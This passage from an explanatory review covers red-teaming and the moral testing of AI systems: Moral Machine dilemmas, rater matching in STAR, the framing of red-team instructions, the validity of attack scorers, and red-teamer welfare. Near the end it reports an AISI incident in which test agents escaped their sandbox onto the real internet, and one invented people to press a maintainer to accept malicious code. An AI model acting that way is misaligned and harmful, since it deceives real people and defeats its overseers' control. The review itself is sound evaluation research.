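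A red team could turn these effects into severity weights, but the effects depend on the answers that the game allowed. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) argues that people appear to want lives treated unequally because they are forced to choose. When Bigman and Gray added the option of treating both groups equally, many people chose it. According to Cosmos' *How morally egalitarian are we?*, the Moral Machine's researchers replied that this result depends on wording. Treating children and the elderly equally sounds fair, but one could describe the same policy as killing them indiscriminately. In Bigman and Gray's second study, which used a less attractive wording, the share of people choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

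The game probably overstates how much people want cars to discriminate, but nobody has a neutral wording that would show by how much. "Treat people equally" is also an incomplete instruction, since a car could follow it by choosing at random or by always staying in its lane.

Answers also depend on whether people are thinking as citizens or as customers. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* describes earlier studies in which nearly 2,000 people gave their views on self-driving cars. They thought pedestrians and a car's occupants should count equally, but they would rather buy a car that put its occupants first.

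### Moral tests that compare two runs

*Metamorphic testing* can find failures even when the tester doesn't know the right answers. It runs a system on related inputs and checks that the expected relation holds between the results. For example, a child's train ticket shouldn't cost more than an adult's for the same journey, whatever the right fares are.

*Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to unavoidable crashes. It derives four principles from a German ethics commission's guidelines, theories of human values and the Moral Machine, and turns each into a relation.

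| Principle | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Treat people equally | If only a pedestrian's age, gender, skin tone or height changes, the car drives in the same way |
| Put people before animals | If there is a person and an animal, the car is less likely to hit the person |
| Minimise casualties | If one lane has fewer people in it, the car hits no more people than are in that lane |
| Consider traffic rules | The car is more likely to hit a pedestrian who is breaking the rules than one who is obeying them |

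The first relation requires that $S(x, y) = S(x, y')$ whenever scenarios $y$ and $y'$ differ only in such an attribute.

The test procedure is as follows:

1. Select some scenarios from an existing pool.
2. Change an attribute in each one, such as a pedestrian's age or the number of people in a lane.
3. Run the original and the changed scenario in a simulator.
4. Check the relations. Save any pair that breaks one, and use the other results to guide further changes.

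Tang and colleagues tried this on the driving system built into a commercial simulator and describe two violations. In the first, the car starts at a speed too high to stop in time, such as 100 km/h, with a woman on the crossing ahead and a girl in the lane to the left. The car tended to hit the girl rather than the woman. In the second, the car hit a pedestrian instead of a boar. The paper shows that the method can find such cases, but it gives no violation rates.

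Neither case shows that the software weighed one life against another. The car may favour one lane regardless of who is in it, which a tester could check by swapping the woman and the girl. Or it may not have detected the girl. Tang and colleagues cite research in which existing detection software missed children at a rate about 20% higher than for adults. If the car missed the girl, a designer can improve the detector without settling any moral question, so the test is still useful.

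The relations need some work before a team could rely on them. Identical driving is too strict a standard, because braking a few centimetres earlier for one pedestrian than for another would count as immoral. The third and fourth relations can also contradict each other. If two people are crossing illegally in one lane and one person is crossing legally in the other, the third relation requires the car to hit the one person, while the fourth favours hitting the two. As with contradictory written rules, no design can satisfy both, so testers would have to keep the number of people in each lane equal when they check the fourth.

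The evidence for the fourth principle is also weaker than it looks. In the survey that Tang and colleagues cite, 86% of respondents chose to hit a girl who was straight ahead and crossing on red, rather than swerve and hit an elderly woman crossing on green. Some respondents may just have wanted the car to stay in its lane.

### Matching raters to the people affected

With language models, people usually judge words, and whether they find a remark hateful may depend on whether it is about them. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) designed the red-teaming exercise in *STAR* around this possibility. They had 225 people attack a chatbot in 8,360 conversations. Each attacker's instructions, generated from a template, specified a rule to break, how hard to push and what kind of use to imitate. For the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a demographic group to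 target.

Two raters then used a four-point scale to judge whether the chatbot had broken the rule, and wrote down their reasons. For attacks on a demographic group, the raters normally belonged to that group. Medical professionals rated the medical conversations, and fact-checkers rated those on public affairs. If the ratings differed by at least two points, a third person read the conversation and both raters' reasons, then gave their own verdict.

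To see if matching made a difference, the researchers also gave some of the conversations to raters from outside the targeted group. Members of the group judged that the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, and outsiders in 41%. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, which could easily be a chance difference. (The paper's text also gives combined figures of 45% and 30%, which don't fit these separate ones.) Attackers who belonged to the targeted group were no more successful than other attackers, so there is more reason to match the raters than the attackers.

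Raters who flag more remarks aren't necessarily more accurate. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people a remark targets have the most relevant experience and the best claim to decide. The raters' written reasons partly support this. Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, which an outsider could easily miss. But outsiders more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge something a user had said, and members of the group may have been too quick to let those failures pass.

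Agreement between raters was moderate, at 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement came from unclear instructions, for example on whether a story containing harmful stereotypes breaks the rule. A developer can fix that by rewriting the instructions. The researchers read a sample of the verdicts and found that the arbitrators usually weighed both sides carefully, but they had no independent standard for checking whether arbitration made the verdicts more accurate.

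STAR also found that the chatbot was more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about some combinations of race and gender, particularly some groups of non-White women, even though it was no more likely to do so about any one race or gender than another. A designer could use this result, which a team testing race and gender separately would have missed.

The STAR exercise was less good at anticipating what bothers ordinary users. The researchers compared its conversations with a set that users had flagged for undesirable behaviour. About 30% of the flagged conversations were about advice and recommendations, but only about 1% of STAR's were. We should expect some gap because STAR was aimed at social harms, but users' complaints seem an obvious place to look for failures that aren't in a policy document.

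### What followed STAR

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with STAR, is a later and larger study of AI-generated images. Its 637 raters came from 30 groups, each a combination of gender, age band and ethnicity. They rated 1,000 images, together with the prompts that had produced them, for harm to themselves and to others. Agreement between raters was only 0.24, partly because the researchers had favoured images that divided earlier raters.

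Differences between groups were real but small. If we pick a woman and a man at random, the woman has a 55% chance of giving the higher harm rating, where 50% would mean no difference. If we pick a Black rater and a White rater, the Black rater has a 57% chance of giving the higher rating. Most of the disagreement must therefore be between people in the same group, so matching raters by demographics can't remove it.

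Small average differences can still change the verdict on particular images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters, a typical size for a safety evaluation. Of the 450 images chosen for possible bias, panels made up entirely of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters would each flag 24 to 28 that panels of everyone else would pass.

The study also compared its untrained raters with people trained to apply a written safety policy. The trained raters judged 24% of the images unsafe and missed many that the untrained raters considered biased. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the trained raters, because the researchers used the higher of each untrained rater's two scores, so an image counted as harmful if a rater found it harmless but thought it might upset others. Still, the trained raters missed bias more often than violent or explicit content, and two automated classifiers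 also did badly on bias.

A small Gemma model could not replace the raters either, because its scores had almost no correlation with people's (0.02). Telling the model which demographic group to represent raised the correlation to 0.23, which is still weak. Larger models might do better.

Raters could also leave comments, which are a good source of ideas about where to look next. Wang, Díaz and colleagues analysed all 5,372 comments in *Just a Strange Pic*. Raters mentioned fear more often than any other emotion, 233 times. Distorted faces and red paint that looked like blood frightened some of them, though the test's categories covered only bias, violence and sexual content. A red team could add distorted images to its search. However, the ideas come mostly from a minority of raters, since a third left no comments and 14% left more than 20 each. Wang and colleagues note that STAR's combination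 of written reasons and arbitration is still an exception, and that most safety evaluations treat disagreement as noise.

### Testing reactions before building anything

STAR's raters could only judge a chatbot that already existed. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) criticizes public red-teaming events for the same limitation, because they let people evaluate finished systems but give them no say in systems still in development.

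*The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) proposes a way to get people's judgements of a technology before it exists. Researchers simulate the technology, assign participants at random to different versions, and measure what they think and do. The simulation may be a written description, a mock-up of an app, virtual reality or a staged encounter. In one experiment, people took orders from a humanoid robot boss whose decisions came from researchers watching through cameras.

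The proposal addresses the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to change when it is new, but that is also when people know least about its effects. By the time the effects are clear, habits and institutions have formed around the technology and made it harder to change.

The grocery company could use the method before building its robot. It might show one group of residents a robot that waits on the kerb ramp, a second group one that waits beside the ramp, and a third group one that waits beside the ramp and blurs its camera images. The groups would then be judging different designs in the same scenario, which are different rows in the same column of the table.

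Rahwan and colleagues list three threats to the validity of such experiments. Participants may not react as real users would, since people are bad at predicting their own feelings even about familiar situations. The technology may turn out differently. Twenty years ago, for example, researchers asked people about mind-enhancing nanotechnology, which nobody has built. Society may also change, as it did when the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots.

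More realistic simulations help only with the first of these, and it isn't clear how much. In Birchler and colleagues' driving study, participants rated the car as slightly less safe when they wore a virtual-reality headset than when they used an ordinary screen, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Letting them control the speed had a clearer effect. If that holds more generally, letting participants interact with the simulation may matter more than improving the graphics.

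To limit the other two threats, Rahwan and colleagues suggest choosing technologies that already exist at least as small prototypes, and studying immediate effects of moderate size. A delivery robot fits these criteria well, but an anti-aging treatment that let people live for centuries would not, because it would change too many other things. The researchers also warn that precise-looking numbers from such experiments can give a false sense of certainty.

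Their main example of success is their own work on self-driving cars, including the Moral Machine, which informed policy recommendations and later legislation. This shows that the work was influential, but not that it predicted people's reactions correctly. Now that robotaxis carry passengers, researchers could check the predictions against what people do.

### Whether a dilemma can have a right answer

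*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) objects to using dilemmas to test whether a machine behaves ethically, because a benchmark needs correct answers and a moral dilemma has none by design. Philosophers use dilemmas to find out which features of a situation affect our intuitions. For example, most people think it is acceptable to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but not to push somebody in front of it to save the same five. Philosophers then look for what explains the difference.

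A benchmark built from the Moral Machine's survey data scores a machine by how closely its choices match players' preferences, and the score is presented as a measure of ethics. LaCroix notes that three of the Moral Machine's researchers soon proposed automating such decisions by aggregating people's votes, although one of them had said the project's original purpose was purely descriptive.

One reply is that there are no moral facts, so public acceptance is the closest thing to ethics that anyone can measure. LaCroix accepts that the data would then be the right tool for measuring acceptance, but says the reply misses the point because researchers often believe they are measuring something else. A company could advertise a car as "ethical" after showing only that the car's choices resembled those of an average group of people.

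Takemoto (2026) continues this practice in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*. He put up to 10,000 Moral Machine dilemmas to each of 75 language model configurations. For each configuration, he calculated nine effects, like the effect of age above, and measured their distance from the human averages. A tenfold increase in model size reduced the distance by about 21%. Takemoto treats this as an improvement in moral judgement. He argues that the method suits questions with no objective answer because it records how strong people's preferences are without labelling any one choice correct.

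This only partly answers LaCroix, because the average judgement then counts as the correct answer. Moral Machine players tended to favour people of higher status, so a model that gave status no weight would score worse than an otherwise identical model that shared the players' bias.

LaCroix's objection applies less to other uses of judgements. The residents who objected to the blocked ramp were not solving a dilemma, and the company can simply stop the robot from waiting there. Dilemmas can also be used as philosophers intended, to find which features of a scenario affect people's judgements. If changing one feature reverses their judgement, that feature is worth varying in a search, whichever answer is right.

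### Judgements that designers should not copy

If a red team judged machines by their outcomes, as people tend to, it would count it as a failure whenever somebody ran into the road and was hurt by a self-driving car, however well the car had responded. Designers might then make the car brake unnecessarily, even for things like plastic bags.

Some of the answers people give are hard to defend under any moral view. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher quoted by Scientific American, gives the example of Moral Machine players who chose to save dogs over criminals.

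A team can reduce the bias towards outcomes by having raters judge the machine's decision before they learn how it turned out. It can also ask a separate group to judge a human who did the same thing. If people excuse the human and blame the machine, the team should find out why before discarding either judgement. People may have a good reason, such as expecting a machine to react faster.

Another option is to let principles overrule the survey, as Tang and colleagues did with age. Moral Machine players preferred to save the young, but the German commission prohibits discrimination by age in unavoidable accidents, and the first of Tang and colleagues' relations follows the commission. The commission's principles are still human judgements, but they are published, so others can challenge them.

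Even a biased judgement is worth knowing about. If residents dislike a harmless feature of the delivery robot, they may refuse to use the robot or campaign against it, and the company would want to know early. It should record these judgements as a forecast of how people will react, separately from its list of the robot's failures.

### When raters disagree

"The Moral Machine experiment" found three broad clusters of countries with different preferences. Across the whole sample, characteristics such as age, gender and income changed the strength of people's preferences but did not reverse any of them. This is some reason to think the most widely shared preferences, such as saving more lives, could apply in many places. But the players were volunteers with internet access, and LaCroix notes that this over-represents countries where access is easy.

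Averaging people's judgements can hide a serious failure. Suppose 100 people, ten of whom use wheelchairs, rate one of the delivery robot's actions. Eight of the wheelchair users call it unacceptable, as do nine of the other 90 people. Only 17% of the raters object, so the action passes by majority vote. It would clearly fail under a rule that rejects an action when most members of any affected group object to it.

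The second rule gives the people affected more protection, but it requires the team to decide in advance which groups count. With enough small groups, some will object to almost anything by chance. STAR handled this by having the affected group rate first and sending only large disagreements to an arbitrator. It kept all three ratings, so anyone who distrusts the arbitrator can still see the original disagreement.

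Measuring each group's view of a single case takes many raters. Rastogi and colleagues collected about 32,000 ratings across 1,000 images and 30 groups, or roughly one rating per group for each image. That is enough to compare groups across hundreds of images, but not to tell whether most people in one group object to a particular image. A team with a limited budget could have a few people rate every case, then recruit more raters from the affected groups for the cases where the first raters disagree.

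## How red-team exercises are run and what they miss

Every red-team exercise begins with deciding what to tell the testers. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, 38 run by people and 190 automated, and found thirteen ways in which the instructions differ.

| What differs | At one end | At the other end |
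|---|---|---|
| Target | Any harmful behaviour | One named risk, such as medical harm |
| Length | One line | Several hundred words |
| Examples | None | Complete worked attacks |
| Definitions of harm | None | Many categories, each with criteria |
| Expertise required | None | A professional licence |
| System and access to it | A chatbot in a chat window | A deployed agent, reached through code |
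| Rules of conduct | A list of forbidden actions | An order to ignore ethical limits |
| Roles | Attacking only | Separate attackers, judges and reporters |
| Scoring | Testers flag bad answers afterwards | The attacker gets a score after each attempt |
| Format of findings | Free | A fixed template |
| Time allowed | 30 minutes | Two weeks |
| Timing | Everyone together at an event | Each tester alone, at any time |
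| Incentives | Pay or prizes | An appeal to help make AI safe |

Instructions for human red-teamers usually open with the goal and often forbid certain actions. Instructions for an attacking model usually give it a role to play and often say that no ethical rules apply, since it might otherwise refuse. Two teams could test the same chatbot for the same harm using almost entirely different instructions. Some reports leave the instructions out, so readers can't always tell whether they differed.

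### Changing only the instructions

To measure how much this matters, Feffer and colleagues took five sets of instructions from real exercises. The instructions came from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. A language model rewrote each set to target one of three harms (loss of autonomy, physical harm or psychological harm) at one of three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broad version named only physical harm, the middle version named loss of life, and the narrow version added a request for instructions to make a particular poison.

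That made 45 versions of the instructions. A small open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, followed each version to write 100 attack prompts, and a standard program refined the prompts against each of five target models. This gave 22,500 attempts (45 × 100 × 5), of which 20,812 produced usable answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each answer from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a successful attack. Everything except the instructions stayed the same for each target.

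| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Target | Broad 18.3%, middle 16.1%, narrow 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

All four effects were statistically significant, but the average effect of the target is misleading because a narrow target helped the attacker for only one of the three harms.

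| Harm | Broad | Middle | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

On GLM-5.2, the largest target model, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% with the broad instructions to 5.3% with the narrow ones. The researchers suggest that naming a severe physical harm makes a well-guarded model refuse. For autonomy, they think a narrow goal left the attacker too little room to search.

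The narrower instructions also asked for something different, which is another possible explanation. Under "autonomy", the middle version was about copyright and other intellectual property, and the narrow version asked for a long passage from a particular novel. With only one example of each, we can't separate the effect of being specific from the effect of what was asked for.

The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker still, because the researchers didn't vary these separately from the rest of the five original sets of instructions. Anthropic's set had examples, Meta's had definitions, and AISI's had both, so the opposite effects of examples and definitions depend heavily on how Anthropic's set compares with Meta's. Testers using Meta's set also had to avoid openly offensive words and keep each message to 30 words, which could easily weaken an attack. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge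 that differences of this kind may explain the result. They got the same overall patterns when a leading proprietary model rewrote the instructions and wrote the attacks, but that repeat started from the same five sets.

In the researchers' statistical model, a typical change in the harm multiplies the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplies them by about 1.31. The first would raise a 17% success rate to about 20%, and the second to about 21%. The instruction properties in the table together account for only about 6% of the variation in which attacks succeeded. Adding the target model, the harm and the original set of instructions raises this to 10%, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

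Even so, a difference of a few percentage points can mislead a designer. If the red team testing one version of a chatbot is given worked examples and the team testing the next version is not, the second version could look safer even though the chatbot hasn't improved.

### Whether instructions decide which risks come to light

Feffer and colleagues conclude more broadly that "coverage is largely a design decision, not a discovery". On this view, the people who write the instructions decide in advance which harms an exercise can find, so a report of few failures is evidence about both the instructions and the model.

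Part of this is true almost by definition, since testers who spend all their time on copyright will not learn much about self-harm. But the experiment measured how often attacks succeeded, which is a poor guide to how many kinds of harm a search has reached. The researchers also did not count discoveries, meaning cases where the attacker came across a harm that its instructions hadn't mentioned.

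The comparison between harms has a different weakness. Attacks aimed at physical harm had the lowest success rate on every target model, which the researchers think is consistent with the extra effort developers put into preventing such harm. If so, the gap between physical and psychological harm mostly reflects the models, and the exercise revealed it because the instructions covered both.

STAR, the exercise that matched raters to the people a remark targets, supports the conclusion more directly. Its instructions focused on social harms, and its testers hardly ever tried the requests for advice that real users often flagged. A proper test would give similar teams either broad or narrow instructions for the same system, then have the failures sorted by kind by people who don't know which team found them. It should also use human testers, because Feffer and colleagues' attacker was a small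 model following instructions meant for people. Some of the model's first attempts, before the refining program improved them, weren't attacks. For example, it once asked "Can you explain the concept of climate change?" when told to find threats to autonomy.

### How the scorer changes the score

A request to explain climate change is also a problem for scoring, because a model that answers it has done nothing wrong. *Comparison requires valid measurement* describes a widely cited study whose list of 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. The list also had ten requests about political activities, but complying would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy for only one of them. A high attack success rate on such a list may just mean that the model is helpful.

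The larger difficulty is deciding which answers count as failures. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming language models. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left it to the model that scored the answers.

The researchers then gave the same 1,040 answers, from two small Llama models under one kind of automated attack, to eight scorers taken from those papers. One scorer searches for refusal phrases, three are models trained to classify harmful text, and four use prompts to have GPT-4o judge the answers. The first author also labelled every answer by hand. The table shows the success rates for two of the trained classifiers and for the human labels.

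| Scorer | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |

A developer would conclude from the HarmBench classifier that Llama-3 is the safer model and from OpenAI Moderation that it is the less safe one, although the human labels show no clear difference. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 real failures, 14 of which were answers to requests for misinformation such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation, which is given only the answer, flagged 32 refusals, mostly because they mentioned the bomb or weapon that the model was refusing to help with.

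All eight scorers agreed on 89% of the answers, but nearly all of those were obvious failures by the attacker. Of the 48 answers that the human labeller counted as successful attacks, the scorers disagreed on 39. The success rate also depended on the cutoff. With one of the GPT-4o prompts, which uses a scale of 1 to 5, counting a 3 or above as harmful gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only a 5 gave 1.3%.

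Large differences, however, appeared whichever scorer was used. The researchers also tried a much stronger attack, and every scorer rated it more successful, by 58 to 91 percentage points. The gaps in Feffer and colleagues' experiment are mostly below eight points and come from a single scorer, so another scorer might well change some of them. The comparisons between harms are probably the most likely to change, because Wan and colleagues' scorers handled different subjects so unevenly.

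One person's labels aren't a perfect standard either. Wan and colleagues' labeller could check whether a piece of code would work, but might accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) notes that panels of human judges often disagree about what counts as a successful attack.

### Why an accurate scorer can still be unfair

If a system really fails in a share $\alpha$ of attempts, the success rate that a scorer reports will on average be

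$$\text{reported rate} = \text{TPR}\times\alpha + \text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real failures that the scorer catches and FPR is the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. *Comparison requires valid measurement* uses this to show how two equally safe systems can get different results. Suppose both fail in half of all attempts. On system A's answers the scorer catches 76% of real failures and wrongly flags 16% of acceptable answers. On system B's the figures are 90% and 30%. The scorer is right 80% of the time on both systems, but reports a success rate of 46% for A and 60% for B.

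A scorer can be less accurate on one model than on others if that model has an unusual way of declining. Testers of Claude 2.1, for example, found that their scorers often mistook one of its safe behaviours for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. A scorer's accuracy has to be checked separately on each system in the comparison, because reporting its overall accuracy doesn't solve the problem.

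As repairs make real failures rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the reported failures, so the reported rate understates the improvement. Suppose a scorer catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable answers. If a repair cuts the true failure rate by three quarters, from 4% to 1%, the reported rate falls by less than a third, from 8.4% to about 5.9%.

Comparing attack methods fairly also requires giving each the same number of tries. In one published comparison, a new method got 392 tries at each request and an established one got a single try. The researchers counted the new method as successful if any of its tries, as selected by another model, produced a harmful answer. The new method scored 89% and the established one 31%. An attack that works 1% of the time has a $1-0.99^{392}$ = 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. *Comparison requires valid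 measurement* reports that sending each plain request 50 times, with the model's randomness turned up, produced at least one harmful answer for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 specialised methods had scored 88% on the same model, with a slightly different scorer.

### People and software compared

Many of the same problems affect comparisons between human and automated red teams. The largest dataset comes from Crucible, a free platform where users try to break the protections on a language model, for example by getting it to reveal a secret. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges over 400 days. Users eventually solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried when they ran programs to generate attempts, compared with 47.6% when they typed everything themselves.

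Success on Crucible has an objective test, which avoids the scoring problem, but the comparison between manual and automated attacks is still not fair. Users chose their own methods, and those who can write an attack program are probably more skilled already. Mulla and colleagues also had to guess which sessions were automated. Their starting rules labelled any session with ten requests or fewer as manual and any with more than 1,000 as automated, so people who gave up quickly would tend to count as manual failures. The researchers work for the company that runs Crucible, which also gives users sample code for automating their attempts.

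Users who combined typing with automation solved 63.1%, compared with 76.9% for those who only used automation. Many in the first group probably began by typing and turned to automation when a challenge proved hard for them, so their lower rate may not mean that human involvement gets in the way.

On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand took about a fifth as long as those who succeeded with a program. Timing began at a user's first attempt and excluded any time spent writing a program beforehand, so the advantage of working by hand may have been larger.

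*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives two further reasons for caution. Open competitions attract many beginners, so the average human success rate is a poor measure of what an expert could do. A program can make many more attempts than a person, so its success rate per attempt looks low even if it finds more failures in an hour.

There is less evidence on cost. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) describe manual work as slow and expensive in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, and say that automation greatly reduces both time and cost. That is plausible, since all the automated attackers in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) typically broke into a test system within about 30 seconds. Pay in the human exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed ranged from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for ten hours of expert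 work. But a fair comparison would include the time people spend setting up an automated search, checking its findings and discarding false alarms.

A higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean a wider search. On the same test system, Gemini Flash-Lite broke in completely in 85% of runs and GPT-4o-mini in only 56%, but GPT-4o-mini took 98 different routes in 100 runs, though some of those routes may exploit the same flaw. A team that wants to confirm a known weakness would prefer Gemini Flash-Lite, while one looking for unknown weaknesses might do better with GPT-4o-mini. The tools that found thousands of prompt injections similarly had many successes but used only a few techniques.

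Combining human and machine ideas seems to help a little. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes a program that chooses from a library of attacks. It succeeded 75% of the time using only attacks that people had developed and 78% using only attacks that it had proposed itself. The paper gives two figures for its success rate with both kinds, 82% and 86%. The larger library may account for some of the gain.

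None of this shows whether people or software find a greater variety of failures for the same money. Researchers could test this by giving both the same budget and system, then counting the distinct failures each finds, including those the other missed.

### The people who do the work

In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) argue that the results also depend on who the testers are. They draw on their own studies of AI workers and on research into content moderators, who remove harmful posts from social media. They point out that social media companies first relied on their own engineers to decide what was harmful, and often underestimated the harms faced by women and minorities. AI companies may be repeating this. The more than 50 outside experts OpenAI recruited to test GPT-4 came mainly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the field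 that deals with abuse of online services.

Employees have secure jobs and usually understand how the models work, but they may not be free to refuse a task or to publish what they find. Some companies hire outside contractors or crowdworkers, who have less protection. Anthropic's early exercise used several hundred untrained crowdworkers. Feffer and colleagues later tested the instructions those workers were given, along with four others.

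Public exercises bring in a wider range of people. Over 2,000 volunteers took part at DEF CON in 2023, and the organisers made the event simple enough for people with no programming experience, including children. But such events take a lot of work to organise and depend on AI companies to provide access and act on the findings. Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking members of marginalised groups to produce examples of their own mistreatment, often for no pay, can become exploitative.

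The work can be distressing. A tester may have to think and write like a harasser or a trafficker, then read the system's responses. Content moderators who see disturbing material every day have developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Red-teamers have the added strain of producing such material themselves, which can cause *moral injury*, the distress of acting against one's own moral code. Gillespie and colleagues cite one study that found similar psychological difficulties among red-teamers, moderators and data labellers, but say there is little research on red-teamers specifically. The comparison with moderators is reasonable, but it doesn't show how common these problems are among red-teamers.

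Employers can offer warnings, breaks, counselling and the right to skip a topic, but workers may not feel free to use them. At the DEF CON event, nobody used the on-call therapists. The organisers took this as a sign that the event was safe, but volunteers may have needed help and not asked for it.

Automation reduces red-teamers' exposure to disturbing material but doesn't end it. Feffer and colleagues automated both the attacks and the scoring, but still read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they checked the results. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026), written by the organisers of a research workshop, treats the conflict between expanding red-teaming and protecting the people who do it as unresolved.

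### Nineteen actions that set off an alarm

Tests sometimes reveal failures they weren't designed to find. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. The institute was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure how well AI agents can hack. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the staff investigated and found that in 10 of 122 runs, agents had gone beyond the test and acted on the real internet, in 19 separate ways.

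In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert and has found no evidence of real harm.

AISI gave the agents internet access to measure what they could do under realistic conditions. It also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the task instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the problem within the rules, but other agents went outside the test even when they had all they needed. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, which AISI says hadn't seemed clearly necessary for models with safety training.

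Earlier tests had looked for this kind of behaviour to some extent. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, notes that AISI had recently tested leading models for cheating and found that all of them cheated. Anthropic's Petri audits had looked for deception and unrequested action, but in invented companies with invented tools. AISI had never seen an agent try to manipulate real people and had not expected behaviour this severe. It is now reviewing past tests in case it missed something similar.

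Stanciuc finds the episode reassuring because the behaviour came to light while somebody was watching, but unsettling because agents improvised harmful tactics as soon as they had the means. There is less reason for reassurance than this suggests, because AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked, and the alert came from general security monitoring after the fact. If the agents had caused no unusual traffic, the institute might have recorded the runs as ordinary attempts to solve a puzzle.

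Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, so these figures can't be read as failure rates of 21% and 3%. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind, so one bad run could lead to several more. AISI also can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

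Stanciuc mentions a July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which an agent escaped its test environment. AISI also refers to recent incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported. OpenAI looks for misbehaviour in planned tests, such as the simulated coding tasks it used to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, but published incidents don't show whether tests like those would have caught them. To find out, a company would have to record how each failure was discovered and whether any earlier test had looked for it. Such a record would be one of the few ways to measure what red-teaming misses.

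### Red-teaming a plan before building it

AISI's account is also relevant to the argument that red-teaming should begin earlier. The institute had judged that the benefits of open internet access outweighed the risks, and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. Before any agent had access, someone reviewing the plan could have asked what a more capable agent might do with it. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access each time and is building monitoring that can stop an agent during a run.

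Majumdar and colleagues want teams to ask such questions at every stage of a system's life, from the first idea to retirement. At the beginning, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all, who might be worse off, and what the system must never do. During design, it would examine how the parts could interact badly and how people might come to rely on the system too much. It would also ask whether operators will be able to see what the system is doing, because monitoring is harder to add later.

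*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, published by the research institute Data & Society with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events. The researchers found that in most exercises, organisers gather a group, give it access to a system, invite it to provoke bad behaviour and then analyse the results. In military and security work, they argue, red teams also examine the organisation behind a system, and often find that its routines are part of the problem. They think public events can help people learn how these systems fail, but want the public involved while developers can still change the design.

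These are good arguments, but they are not evidence that early red-teaming leads to better systems. The interviews can show what practitioners think is missing, but not what would have happened if a team had started sooner. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that cybersecurity methods may not transfer well to AI, because models behave unpredictably and social factors matter so much.

The more direct evidence is thin. The US Navy's war games of the 1920s and 1930s influenced which ships it bought, but they are only one example. The robots whose makers questioned their plans in advance could handle more hazards on paper, but the test assumed every planned response would work. AISI's case is also suggestive, though it is much easier to think of the right question after an incident than before one.

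An early review also has no running system to test. Reviewers can suggest that an agent might contact strangers, but they can't tell how often it would, and an imaginative team can list more dangers than anyone could prepare for. Some failures would also be hard to foresee. For example, few reviewers would have predicted that agents in separate runs would find each other's messages on a public website and start to cooperate.

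The most useful evidence would come from an experiment in which several teams built the same modest system. Half the teams, chosen at random, would have a red team question their design, and the other half would have a red team test their finished product for the same number of hours. Independent testers could then compare the failures that remained, and the organisers could add up what each team had spent on repairs.
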